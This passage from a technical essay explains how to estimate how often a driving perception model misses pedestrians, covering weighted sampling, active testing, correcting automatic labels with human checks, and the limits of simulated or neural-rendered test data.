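where the sum runs over the groups. The variance is smallest when each group's n is proportional to W × √(p × (1 − p)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. It requires a guess at each miss rate, perhaps from the old test set. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

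The table shows the expected results of different ways of allocating the 1,000 labels. Standard errors are in percentage points, after weighting.

| Method | Hard frames labelled | Easy frames labelled | Miss rate without weights | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | About 100 | About 900 | 4% | 0.62 |
| Stratified, same shares as in the data | 100 | 900 | 4% | 0.55 |
| Stratified, Neyman allocation | 341 | 659 | 11% | 0.43 |
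| In proportion to expected error | 775 | 225 | 24% | 0.62 |
| Mostly hard frames | 900 | 100 | 28% | 0.91 |
| Only hard frames | 1,000 | 0 | 31% | Not correctable |

With 1,000 labels, Neyman allocation gives the same precision as about 2,080 randomly chosen labels, so it roughly halves the labelling needed. The weights are essential, because without them the same labels would give an estimated miss rate of 11 per cent.

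A general way to weight the labels is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator from survey statistics. If frame i had a chance πᵢ of entering the sample, a miss in it counts as 1/πᵢ misses:

estimated miss rate = (1/N) × Σ 1/πᵢ,

where N is the number of frames in the pool and the sum runs over the misses in the sample. In the fifth row of the table, the annotators would find about 279 misses in hard frames, each of which counts as 11.1, and one in an easy frame, which counts as 900. The total is 4,000 misses in 100,000 frames, which is correct.

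Weighting cannot correct the estimate in the last row, because the easy frames had no chance of being selected. The raw figure of 31 per cent is far too high. If the developer assumes that the detector finds everyone in the easy frames, the estimate is 3.1 per cent, which is too low.

A developer can make the same mistake by reusing frames that annotators labelled for training. *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) describes a method for driving data that sends a frame to annotators only if it is both new to the dataset and influential for the current model. The method gives the other frames the model's own labels or leaves them unlabelled for now. Developers need to know each frame's chance of selection to estimate a miss rate by weighting the labelled frames.

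In the fourth row, sampling in proportion to expected error makes a hard frame 31 times as likely to be chosen as an easy one. This is no more precise than random sampling here, because it leaves only 225 labels for the easy frames, which contain nearly a quarter of the misses. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) uses a better rule, sampling in proportion to the root mean square of the expected error. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a miss, this is the square root of its probability. A hard frame is then 5.6 times as likely to be chosen as an easy one, and the standard error is again 0.43.

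How many labels a developer saves depends on how well the groups separate images the model gets wrong from those it gets right. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) grouped images by a prediction of whether the tested classifier was right about them. They needed about a tenth as many labels as a random sample to estimate accuracy equally precisely on CIFAR-10, and about a fifth as many on a collection of car photographs. On a third dataset, Dmlab Frames, they saved no labels. They selected all the images at once because companies usually contract out annotation as a single job. All their experiments were on image classification.

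### A miss that counts as ten thousand

Weighted estimates can be badly wrong when the detector makes mistakes with high confidence, because the sampler rarely selects those frames. Suppose a pedestrian is lying in the road in 500 of the 100,000 frames, but the detector reports an empty street with high confidence. The sampler therefore gives each of these frames only a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection.

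The expected number of these frames in the sample is 500 / 10,000 = 0.05. About 95% of the time, the sample contains none of them. The estimated miss rate is then about half a percentage point too low, and the developer cannot detect the error from the labels. In nearly all the other cases, the sample contains one such frame, which counts as 10,000 misses and adds 10 percentage points to the estimate. The method is unbiased because its estimates average to the true miss rate over many samples, but the developer takes only one sample.

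The usual remedy is to guarantee every frame a minimum chance of being labelled. If a fifth of the 1,000 labels go to frames drawn at random, every frame has at least a 1 in 500 chance, and no miss can count as more than 500. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that if every frame always has at least a fraction β of the chance it would have in a uniform draw, the variance for a rare yes-or-no outcome is at most roughly 1/β times that of a random sample. Here β is 0.2, so the variance is at most about five times as large.

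The random fifth would include one of the 500 frames on average, but there is a 37 per cent chance that it includes none. A minimum chance of selection limits the damage from a blind spot but does not guarantee that the developer finds it.

### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that chooses inputs one at a time instead of fixing each input's chance of selection in advance. A second model, called the surrogate, estimates how wrong the tested model is likely to be on each unlabelled input. The method draws one input at random, favouring those with a high expected error, and an annotator labels it. The developer can retrain the surrogate with the new label before the next draw.

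The chances change with every draw, so the weights do too. If the developer draws M inputs from a pool of N, and the method gave the m-th one a probability q, its error has the weight

v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

When all remaining inputs are equally likely to be chosen, q is 1 / (N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. In a large pool, an input that is twice as likely to be chosen has a weight of about one half.

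Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. These are all image classification tasks. With a driving detector, the surrogate would also have to predict errors on pedestrians the detector missed.

The accuracy of the estimates depends heavily on the surrogate. When Kossen and colleagues used a network trained on only 250 clothing pictures as its own surrogate, the estimates were worse than those from random sampling. On CIFAR-100, the tested network's own uncertainty underestimated its error on some images by orders of magnitude, because the network was confidently wrong about them. A group of separately trained networks detected most of these mistakes.

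Making the surrogate different from the tested model helped more than making it more accurate. On the clothing pictures, the best surrogate was a random forest, a model built from decision trees that needs little compute, because its mistakes differed from the network's. On CIFAR-10, five small networks were a better surrogate than one large one.

*Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a later method, which uses the surrogate to predict the errors on all the unlabelled inputs instead of weighting the labelled ones. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues found that this sometimes gave the most accurate estimate when there were very few labels. But any mistake in the surrogate's predictions carries over into the estimate. If the surrogate wrongly predicts with certainty that the detector finds pedestrians lying in the road, the estimate counts no misses among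 them, however often the developer repeats the test.

### Labels made with hindsight

A car's perception model must process each frame in a fraction of a second. A model that labels recordings offline can spend longer on each frame, and it can find a half-hidden cyclist by following the track back from a later frame in which the cyclist is in full view.

*Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system for lidar, built at Waymo. A large detector processes five lidar sweeps at a time, and a tracker links its detections across the whole recording. The system then collects all the laser points that fell on each object. For a parked car, it fits a single box to the points from every frame, so it can use both the rear, recorded on the approach, and the front, recorded after passing. For a moving car, a network predicts a separate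 box for each frame using the frames before and after it.

On the Waymo Open dataset, the full system scored 84.5 points of average precision for vehicles, compared with 74.6 for the same team's single-frame detector. The gain for pedestrians was smaller, from 78.0 to 82.9.

Qi and colleagues also asked three experienced labellers to relabel five recordings, each about 20 seconds long, and then scored the new human labels and the automatic ones against the dataset's published labels. The table gives the average precision for vehicles at two overlap thresholds.

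| Boxes and required overlap | Human labels | Automatic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three-dimensional, 0.7 | 86.45 | 85.37 |
| Three-dimensional, 0.8 | 60.49 | 56.93 |
| Seen from above, 0.7 | 93.86 | 92.80 |
| Seen from above, 0.8 | 86.27 | 87.55 |

The automatic labels did about as well as those from human labellers. The low human score of 60.49 reflects how much experienced labellers disagree about the exact edges of a box. Most of the automatic system's extra error was in the height of the boxes, which matters little for braking decisions.

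But the comparison covers under two minutes of driving and only vehicles, so it does not show how automatic labels compare with human ones for pedestrians. At a busy intersection that Qi and colleagues examined, the system missed sitting pedestrians and heavily hidden objects, and it mistook similarly shaped objects for cars.

Automatic labelling has since become routine. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes it as a pivotal part of industrial data platforms. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) presents the nuPlan dataset, whose object labels come from an offline system modelled on such methods. nuPlan uses these labels to test planning, and for that purpose they only have to be much better than the output of the car's own perception system.

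*BeyondSight* (2026) adds labels to nuScenes for objects that have gone out of sight. The labelled positions are off by 0.50 metres on average, and 95 per cent are within 2 metres of the reference. Under the 2-metre matching rule that nuScenes uses, a perfect detector would therefore score a miss and a false alarm on about 5 per cent of these labels. The average error rises from 0.14 metres for objects hidden for up to 2 seconds to 1.11 metres for those hidden for 4 to 6 seconds. It is 0.24 metres when an object reappears and the system can interpolate between the two sightings, compared with 0.56 metres when the system has to extrapolate.

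Labels of this quality can be very useful for training. In *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (2025), detectors trained on automatic labels for everyday photographs were competitive with detectors trained on human labels. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that its labels, which explain driving decisions, do not have to be perfect to improve a driving model. An automatic judge agreed with human evaluators about these labels 92 per cent of the time. The 8 per cent disagreement would matter more in testing, because it is twice the miss rate in the example above.

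### When the labeller misses the same pedestrian

Suppose a developer uses automatic labels as the reference for all 100,000 frames. For every 1,000 pedestrians, the tested detector misses 40. The automatic labeller finds 28 of those 40. The other 12 have no label, so they are not counted as misses. The labeller also misplaces its box for 2 pedestrians that the detector located correctly, and these are wrongly counted as misses. The measured miss rate is (28 + 2) / 1,000, or 3 per cent, when the true rate is 4 per cent.

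More automatic labels would not fix this. With 100,000 of them, the standard error is only 0.05 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 3.1 per cent does not contain the true rate.

The labeller in this example could still be very accurate overall. If it misses 2 per cent of all pedestrians and its errors are independent of the detector's, it overlooks about 1 of the detector's 40 misses. With the same miss rate but a correlation of 0.41 between the two models' errors, it overlooks 12. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a much higher correlation, 0.71, between two similar image classifiers. A labeller's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how many of the detector's misses it will find.

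The two models' errors are likely to be correlated because the models often learn from the same recordings, with the same sensors and the same list of classes. If the training data contain few people sitting down, both models may miss them, and another ten seconds of footage of a sitting person gives the labeller little new information. These shared errors could hide a high miss rate for wheelchair users in particular.

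The problem is worse if the detector was trained on labels from the same automatic labeller. Qi and colleagues trained a detector on human labels for 10 per cent of their recordings and automatic labels for the rest. It scored 70.0, compared with 71.2 for a detector trained entirely on human labels. They scored both detectors against human labels, so the comparison is fair. Had they used their automatic labels instead, mistakes the detector had copied from those labels would probably have counted as correct.

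*SCOUT* (2025), a study of traffic conflicts, treated mostly automatic labels as human ground truth. It used 90,000 driving scenes, 10,000 of which had labels from a mostly automatic annotator. It trained and tested a second model on those labels, used that model to label the other 80,000 scenes, and then trained and tested its own system on the second model's labels. The system's score therefore measures agreement with the second model, whose labels may differ from what a person would have seen.

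### Correcting automatic labels with human ones

A small human sample can correct the bias in a large automatic one. Let Z be 1 if the detector really missed a pedestrian and 0 if it did not, and let A be the same judgement according to the automatic labels. For every pedestrian, Z = A + (Z − A), so the averages over all pedestrians satisfy

true miss rate = average of A + average of (Z − A).

The developer can calculate the average of A from all N frames without any human labels. The average of (Z − A) is the labeller's bias, and the developer can estimate it by having people check n frames drawn at random:

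corrected miss rate = (1/N) × Σ A + (1/n) × Σ (Z − A),

where the first sum covers all N frames and the second only those that people checked. The estimate is unbiased however bad the automatic labels are, because the second term corrects whatever error is in the first.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this approach as prediction-powered inference in *Science* in 2023. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) describes the second term as a "rectifier" that removes the predictions' bias. Fogliato and colleagues point out that, for estimating an average, the method is the same as the difference estimator survey statisticians already used.

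In the example, the miss rate is 3 per cent according to the automatic labels. People check 1,000 randomly chosen frames and find that the automatic labels omitted 12 misses and included 2 false ones. The correction is (12 − 2) / 1,000, or 1 percentage point, so the corrected miss rate is 4 per cent.

The standard error has two parts. Z − A is 1 for 12 pedestrians, −1 for 2 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 14/1,000 − 0.01² = 0.0139. The variance of A is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291. Together they give

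√(0.0139 / 1,000 + 0.0291 / 100,000) = 0.0038,

or about 0.38 percentage points. Using the 1,000 human labels alone gives the same 4 per cent with a standard error of 0.62. To match the corrected estimate without automatic labels, the developer would need about 2,700 human ones.

This saving depends on how closely the automatic labels match the human ones. If the labeller had found only 10 of the 40 misses and wrongly flagged 10 other cases, it would have put the miss rate at 2 per cent. The correction would bring this back to 4 per cent, but with a standard error of 0.63 percentage points, slightly larger than that from the human labels alone. A developer can guard against this by multiplying A by a factor λ between 0 and 1 in both terms, which reduces the influence of a poor labeller. With the best λ, the variance is roughly 1 − ρ² times that of the human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation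 between Z and A. In the original example, ρ is 0.80 and the best λ is 0.92, so using λ = 1 gives almost the same variance.

Inputs for human labelling can also be chosen by weighted rather than random sampling. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues favour inputs whose automatic labels are likely to need a large correction, then weight the corrections as in active testing. With up to 500 labels, this was generally more accurate than random sampling on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, another collection of small photographs, though it was only about as accurate on Tiny-ImageNet with a λ of 1.

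Active testing without the automatic labels did worse than random sampling on both datasets. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate, which predicted the errors badly and so gave unhelpful weights. Correcting automatic labels made the estimate less sensitive to those weights, because less error was left to weight. Their experiments covered image classification and tables of numbers, but not object detection.

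### Very low miss rates and pedestrians without a label

The calculation becomes unreliable when disagreements are rare. Suppose the automatic labels put the miss rate at 0.05 per cent, and people check 1,000 frames and find no disagreements. The formula gives a standard error of only 0.007 percentage points. But by the zero-failure bound, the automatic labeller could still be overlooking the model's misses on up to 0.3 per cent of pedestrians, six times the estimated miss rate.

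To claim a total below 1 in 1,000, the developer would have to show that the overlooked misses make up less than 0.05 per cent. That takes about 6,000 checks with no overlooked misses found, twice the minimum for a direct test. However, the detector could pass this check even if the labeller had already found some misses, while the smallest direct test allows none.

The developer doesn't know which pedestrians the detector missed, so it can't test the labeller on those alone, though that would be more efficient. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* notes the same problem with automatic judges in general. Measuring how a judge treats wrong answers requires examples of them, and people may have to screen many cases to find them.

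Real frames can also contain several pedestrians or none. If annotators check only the pedestrians in the automatic labels, anyone both models missed can never be sampled, and the correction leaves that person out. Annotators therefore have to search whole frames.

The developer then corrects the average numbers of pedestrians and misses per frame. Suppose the automatic labels give 5 pedestrians and 0.15 misses per frame, a miss rate of 3 per cent. People who search a sample of the frames find, on average, 0.1 more pedestrians and 0.055 more misses per frame than the automatic labels gave. Adding these differences gives a corrected miss rate of 0.205 / 5.1, or 4.0 per cent. The standard error should be based on the variation between drives, because frames from one drive are correlated.

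Any mistakes in the human labels also carry over into the correction. An annotator who starts from the automatic boxes may too readily assume that a patch of road without a box is empty, so people should search at least some of the frames without seeing those boxes.

### Tests on driving data

The largest saving in labelling on street scenes comes from *MetaAT*, by Su, Li and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Bosch, which applies active testing to models that label every pixel. They argue that labelling whole images is wasteful when most errors occur in small regions, such as the edges of objects. They therefore divide each image into 900 patches and train a separate network to predict the tested model's error in each patch from the image, the model's output and the uncertainty of that output. People label only the selected patches, and the weights from active testing correct for the selection.

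On Cityscapes, labelling 0.07 per cent of the data, or about 630 patches for every 1,000 images, gave an estimate within 1.36 per cent of the value calculated from all the labels. When Su and colleagues compared methods using the same patch size, their method's average error was up to 87 per cent lower than that of the next best method.

These are relative errors in the model's loss, the quantity that training minimises. A loss of 0.50 would be estimated at between about 0.493 and 0.507. That is accurate enough to show whether a new version is better overall, but it does not give a miss rate for pedestrians, because the loss averages over roads, sky and buildings as well as people.

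Su and colleagues also tried the method on three object detectors, but only on COCO's everyday photographs and only against random sampling. The method selects among the detector's own candidate objects, so it probably would not lead an annotator to a pedestrian who is not among them.

*Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures the time needed to label real test drives as a reference for testing a system that finds parking spaces. Fully automatic labels reached an F1 score of 79.2 per cent. When people labelled every detection with a confidence below 80 per cent, the score rose to 90 per cent, and labelling took 7.7 minutes instead of 26.3. A perfect score would have required about 90 per cent of the full labelling time, even assuming people made no mistakes.

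This saving is useful, but it comes from labelling only the doubtful cases. People never check the high-confidence detections, so the new labels can't be used to estimate the errors that remain. The 90 per cent score was measured against human labels for the same drives. On new drives without such labels, a developer would also have to check a random sample of the high-confidence detections.

Neither study estimated how often a driving detector misses pedestrians. The twofold to tenfold savings from stratified sampling and active testing come from image classification, so a developer would have to test both methods on fully labelled driving data before relying on similar savings.

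### Removing frames from the old test set

All these methods need recordings from the target roads, but privacy rules or the cost of sending data may prevent those recordings from leaving the cars. *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift* (Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou, 2023) proposes collecting only summaries. The car counts how often selected neurons in the network reach different levels of activation as it drives, and the developer receives the counts as histograms, without the images.

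The developer then runs the old labelled test set through the same network and removes items so that its histograms match those from the road. For every neuron and every range of activation, the share of test items in that range may differ from the share of road items by at most a tolerance ε. Removing an item to correct one neuron's histogram can make another's match worse, so Cheng and colleagues use an optimisation program to find the smallest set of items to remove. The failure rate on the remaining items is the new estimate.

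They tried this on handwritten digits, using a test set with too many sevens, eights and nines. With 20 neurons, a tolerance of 1 percentage point and up to 20,000 removable items, the program usually finished in under 15 minutes on a laptop. In most runs, the mix of digits in the reduced test set moved closer to the mix in simulated operation. They did not check whether the estimated accuracy also moved closer to the true accuracy, and they call their results preliminary.

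Removing items is a coarse form of importance weighting, in which each weight is either 0 or 1, and it relies on the same assumption about the shift. In the earlier example with 900 daytime and 100 night frames, matching a city with 40 per cent night frames means keeping all 100 night frames and only 150 daytime ones. This discards 750 labels and gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for weighting.

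Matching each neuron separately can also hide a missing combination of conditions. Suppose the frames from the cars' current driving are split equally between dry days and rainy nights, while the old test set is split equally between rainy days and dry nights. Half the frames in each set are dark and half are wet. If one neuron measures darkness and another measures rain, their histograms could be the same for both sets. The program would then remove nothing, although the test set contains no rainy nights.

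## Testing on simulated and altered sensor data

Reweighting cannot add rainy nights to a test set that has none, but a developer can simulate as many as the computing budget allows. No one has to label the simulated data by hand, because the simulator already stores the position of each pedestrian it draws. It is harder to make sure that the perception model reacts to a simulated pedestrian as it would to a real one.

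### Scenes built in a game engine

Artists build three-dimensional models of streets, cars and people. A script places them in a scene and sets the weather and time of day. The simulator then calculates the colour of every pixel in a virtual camera, or traces virtual laser beams to the surfaces they hit. It also records the class and bounding box of every object. The open simulator CARLA works this way. NVIDIA's DriveSim uses physics-based rendering to produce images that look like photographs, according to *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao, 2024).

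A simulator's labels describe the virtual scene exactly, but they may not match what an annotator would have recorded. For example, a simulator can output a box for a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van, so the tester has to decide how much of a person must be visible to count.

*Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) deals with several such differences in digital twins, or virtual copies, of real road junctions, which it uses to train detectors for roadside lidars. To be useful, the twins needed corrections to their coordinates, the density of their laser points and the way boxes were drawn around objects. They also had no pedestrians, riders or street clutter. The missing clutter would also matter in a test, because the test couldn't show whether a detector mistakes signposts for people.

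A game engine can also produce a huge number of frames with little variety. Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, brightened and darkened images from a simple driving game to find out when a steering network would fail. The network made more than 10 million predictions, but from only about 21,500 original frames on two virtual circuits. The label for each frame was the steering angle that an automatic controller had chosen, although other angles can sometimes also be right.

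### Real drives, reconstructed and edited

Neural rendering starts from a recorded drive, so nobody has to model the street by hand. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network learns a colour and density for every point in the scene. To draw an image from a new position, the program follows a ray from each pixel into the scene and combines the colours along it. Training adjusts the network until its images match the recorded ones.

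*Pensieve Perception* (Hess, 2025) presents two such systems that simulate camera and lidar data together. NeuRAD uses a neural field, while the later SplatAD represents the scene as many small, translucent blobs called Gaussians. These are faster to draw than a neural field, and SplatAD also improves image quality.

A developer can change both the recorded car's path and the other road users if the program models moving objects separately from the background. *Real2Sim* (2026) does this with Gaussians, so they can move a car from one lane to another. Its renderings of two Waymo Open recordings closely match the originals, but the published comparisons use the same stretches of video that the system trained on. Reproducing those is much easier than rendering the street from a position where no camera has been.

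The labels are the boxes from the original recording, and when the developer moves a car, its box moves with it. Someone therefore has to label the drive only once, and every variation can reuse those labels. Any errors in the original labels carry over. If an annotator overlooked a pedestrian, the program treats that person as part of the background and may draw an unlabelled smear along the pavement.

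The opposite error occurs when the label is correct but the rendered image is poor. NeuRAD treats every moving object as rigid, which suits cars but not people, whose arms and legs move as they walk. If a pedestrian is rendered as an unrecognisable blur and the detector misses it, the miss reflects the renderer's limits more than the detector's.

### Scenes generated by a world model

A driving world model learns from video how a scene changes as a car moves through it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) writes this as

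p(next observation | all observations so far, the car's actions, c),

where c stands for any further instructions, such as a layout of the road. The model draws a likely next frame, adds it to the history and repeats the process, so it can invent scenes that nobody recorded.

Waymo (2026) adapted its world model from Genie 3, a general-purpose model by Google DeepMind. The adapted model produces both camera and lidar data, and engineers can control it with text, driving commands or a scene layout. Waymo's example simulations include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant. The Decoder points out that Waymo's announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations.

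*HelloWorld* (2026) describes a smaller system, with 2 billion parameters, that generates synchronised video for seven cameras and has a separate branch for lidar. It trains on recorded histories but continues from its own output when it runs, so small errors can build up over a long scene. Lidar output is still unusual. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), most generative world models work mainly with images, while production cars routinely combine cameras, lidar and radar.

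A generated scene is usually labelled with the instruction used to create it. If a developer asks for a cyclist at a certain position, the label records one there, but the generator may draw the cyclist two metres away, leave him out or add a second one. Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao had this problem when they used ChatGPT to describe photographs from the KITTI dataset and DALL-E 3, an image generator, to redraw them from the descriptions. They could not precisely control the number or position of cars, so they had to label the new images by hand, which removes the main advantage of simulation.

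Simulated data also needs to do more than look real. *WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) compared driving world models on a wide range of tests and found none that did well on all of them. Models with convincing textures often produced scenes that broke the laws of physics, and those with stable geometry were worse at realistic behaviour.

### Searching for rain that causes a failure

A developer can also alter real recordings. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) took 123 nuScenes recordings made in clear weather and added artificial rain to the lidar data. Their rain model deletes some laser points, shifts others and adds false ones where a beam bounces off a raindrop. The original labels stay valid because the cars are still in the same places.

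The researchers wanted to find the most likely rain that would make the system fail. At each step of a recording, a search program picks a random disturbance and calculates its probability from the rain model. The score for a sequence of disturbances is the sum of the logarithms of their probabilities, with a large penalty if the recording ends without a failure. The program makes up to 2,000 attempts per recording and concentrates on choices that have scored well so far.

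The system failed if it lost track of a vehicle, placed it more than 2 metres from its true position, or predicted a path that ended more than 15 metres from the real one. Failures that also happened without rain did not count.

In a simpler demonstration, each laser point on one turning car had a 10 per cent chance of disappearing. The search found that deleting 15 points in a single frame made the detector reverse the car's heading, so the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. An older method, which deletes the points that most affect the detector's output, removed 112 points and made the detector miss the car.

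| Rain and type of failure | Recordings with a failure: guided search | Recordings with a failure: random search |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 mm an hour, tracking or prediction | 51.2% | 25.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm an hour, tracking or prediction | 31.7% | 22.1% |
| 5 to 15 mm an hour, prediction only | 29.3% | 21.9% |

All the failures in the first two rows were tracking failures caused by poor detections. The experiment did not count missed objects, so it gives no miss rate for the detector.

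It also doesn't show how often the system would fail in heavy rain, because the 51.2 per cent is the share of recordings in which the search succeeded at least once. If random rain makes a system fail on 1 drive in 1,000, and a tester replays each recording 2,000 times with different random rain, 86 per cent of the recordings will produce at least one failure.

The likelihood score can't be used as a failure rate either, because it applies to one exact pattern of disturbances. If a car has 100 laser points and each has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing, the most likely single pattern is that none disappear, but this happens only about once in 38,000 frames. A typical frame loses about 10 points, and there are a vast number of ways to do so, each less likely than losing none. The probability of a failure is the sum over all the patterns that cause one, and the search looks for only the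 most likely one.

To estimate the failure rate, a developer would sample rain at random from the rain model, count the failures and weight each intensity of rain by how much driving takes place in it. If the samples came from a search that favours harmful rain, importance weights could correct for that bias. Both methods estimate the failure rate in modelled rain, which may differ from real rain.

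### The same scene, real and simulated

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two ways a simulator can mislead. It can be easier than the road and hide real failures, which creates false confidence. It can also have faults of its own, which cause false alarms and waste engineers' time on failures that would never happen on the road. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, 132 directly compared simulation with reality in some way.

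In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) ran the same perception models on real nuScenes frames and on versions of those frames produced by NeuRAD, a neural rendering method. They tested three camera-based object detectors (FCOS3D, PETR and BEVFormer) and MapTRv2, which maps lane dividers, road edges and crossings.

They also measured agreement by scoring the output on rendered frames as if the output on real frames were the truth, then doing the reverse and averaging the two scores. Identical outputs would score 100, though outputs on even two real photographs taken a moment apart would probably score less. The other scores in the table are mean average precision. The "adapted" models were trained further on real images that another network had altered to look like NeuRAD's.

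| Model | Real | Rendered | Agreement | Real, adapted | Rendered, adapted | Agreement, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 46.3 | 32.5 | 24.5 | 57.3 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 55.4 | 31.4 | 26.1 | 67.9 |
| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 76.6 | 37.5 | 33.0 | 80.7 |
| MapTRv2 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 67.1 | 25.2 | 24.3 | 73.9 |

FCOS3D lost more than half its score on images that showed the same streets and cars. Most of the loss came from missed and false detections, not from badly placed boxes. The adapted MapTRv2 scored almost the same on both kinds of image, 25.2 and 24.3. Its agreement between them was only 73.9, so it often made different errors on each.

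Adapting the model narrows the gap by changing the model under test, so the developer has to release the adapted version. Lindström and colleagues conclude that adaptation causes little or no loss of accuracy on real data, but PETR's score on real images fell by 7.2 points.

These were also the easiest images for NeuRAD to render, because each lay between recorded frames it had trained on. When Lindström and colleagues moved the virtual car 2 metres sideways, less than the width of a lane, the adapted BEVFormer's agreement fell from 77.4 to 59.5 on a smaller set of scenes. Some of this drop is legitimate, since the cameras' view changes with the car's position, but there are no real photographs from the shifted position to show how much of it is.

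The comparison excluded night scenes and heavy rain because no neural rendering method for driving could reproduce lens flare or water spray at the time. It therefore covers the conditions in which real test data is most plentiful.

Their tests with MapTRv2 also show how much overlap between training and test streets can raise a score. On real images, MapTRv2 scored 64.5 with the original nuScenes split, which has many such overlaps, and 26.6 when the training and test places were separate. The two test sets contain different scenes, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

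For lidar, *LiDARsim* (2020) builds its simulator from real recordings and describes the remaining gap between simulated and real data as very small. *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023) measures such a gap using recordings from a 2022 race between autonomous cars in Las Vegas. GPS gave the position of every vehicle, so the real laser points could be labelled and each scene copied exactly in a simulator. Because the recordings come from a race track, they include no pedestrians.

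### Which objects the detector misses

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao compared detections one object at a time. They took 90 KITTI photographs and made synthetic versions with the same layout, including one set restyled to look like CARLA. They then counted the large, nearby objects that a detector found in one version but not in the other.

In one example, the detector missed two of six nearby cars in the real photograph. In the synthetic version it found both but missed a car it had found in the real one, so a test on the synthetic image would have hidden two real failures and reported a false one. The number of misses changed only from two to one, although the result changed for three of the six cars.

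Over the 90 images, the CARLA-style versions produced at least 105 such disagreements for the detector FCOS and 215 for Faster R-CNN, even after Cheng and colleagues tuned the images' contrast, brightness and sharpness to reduce them. The best settings differed between detectors. They tuned and measured on the same 90 images, so new images would probably show more disagreements.

A model can also give the same output for a real image and its simulated copy, but for different reasons. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) studied a steering network and a model that marks lane lines and drivable road, using 2,126 pairs of frames from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, a game-engine copy of the same drives. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that would alter the model's output, which shows the parts of the image that the output depends on.

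Agreement between outputs was only weakly related to agreement between these decisive parts, with rank correlations between −0.21 and 0.13. In one pair of images, adjusting the synthetic image to make the two outputs for drivable road match reduced the difference between them by 74 per cent but made the decisive parts 16 per cent less alike. If a model finds the road's edge from a kerb in the simulator but from a painted line in reality, its outputs may agree only until the paint wears off. However, the method for finding the decisive parts is noisy, and the study did not test object detection.

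### Why equal averages are not enough

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled pedestrians and a simulated twin of each, with these invented results:

| | Pedestrians | Missed in real frames | Missed in simulated frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 18 (2%) | 36 (4%) |
| Night | 100 | 22 (22%) | 4 (4%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) |

The overall miss rates are identical because the simulator is too hard by day and much too easy at night, and the two errors cancel out. If the developer uses it to predict the miss rate in a city where 40 per cent of pedestrians appear at night, the prediction is still 4 per cent, while the true rate is 10 per cent. Developers mostly want simulation for mixes of conditions that differ from those they have recorded, so this kind of error is likely to matter.

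If miss rates in simulation matched the real ones in every condition, the simulator would give the right overall rate even if the model missed different people in simulation. It would still be a poor tool for finding faults. If only 10 of the 40 real misses also occurred in simulation, engineers would never see the other 30, and three-quarters of the simulated misses they studied would not occur on real data.

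The overlap also determines how many real labels simulation can replace. A developer can use a small labelled sample of real scenes to correct the results of a large simulation, just as they would correct automatic labels. With 10 shared misses out of 40, the correlation between real and simulated misses is 0.22, and the developer saves at most 5 per cent of the real labels. With 30 shared misses, the correlation is 0.74 and the saving rises to about 55 per cent. Both savings estimates assume that the simulated scenes occur in the same proportions as real ones.

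### Validating the simulator

Some scenes, such as a toddler behind a reversing car or a street in heavy smoke, are too dangerous or too rare to record often enough for testing. A simulator can run the same scene for every new software version, with many copies in parallel. It can also change one thing at a time, such as the pedestrian's coat or the density of the smoke, which real recordings rarely allow.

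But the developer has to show that the simulated smoke affects the model as real smoke does, which requires labelled recordings of real smoke. If a model misses 10 per cent of pedestrians in smoke, measuring that rate to within 3 percentage points, at 95 per cent confidence, takes almost 400 independent pedestrians. A developer with those recordings could estimate the miss rate directly. The simulator would then be useful for testing variations on them, assuming it stays accurate for somewhat thicker smoke or a pedestrian in a different place. There is probably no real test set for Waymo's elephant.

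Measuring how closely the images resemble real ones takes less work, but the evidence for it is mixed. Lindström and colleagues found that two common measures of image similarity tracked BEVFormer's agreement well. One of them, a version of the Fréchet distance, doesn't need matching pairs of images, so it also works for edited scenes without real counterparts. However, Safaei and colleagues cite other research in which the same two measures poorly predicted how well a model does its task. Lindström and colleagues also tested only dry daytime scenes. Checking how closely simulated smoke resembles real smoke still requires real images of smoke, though not labels.

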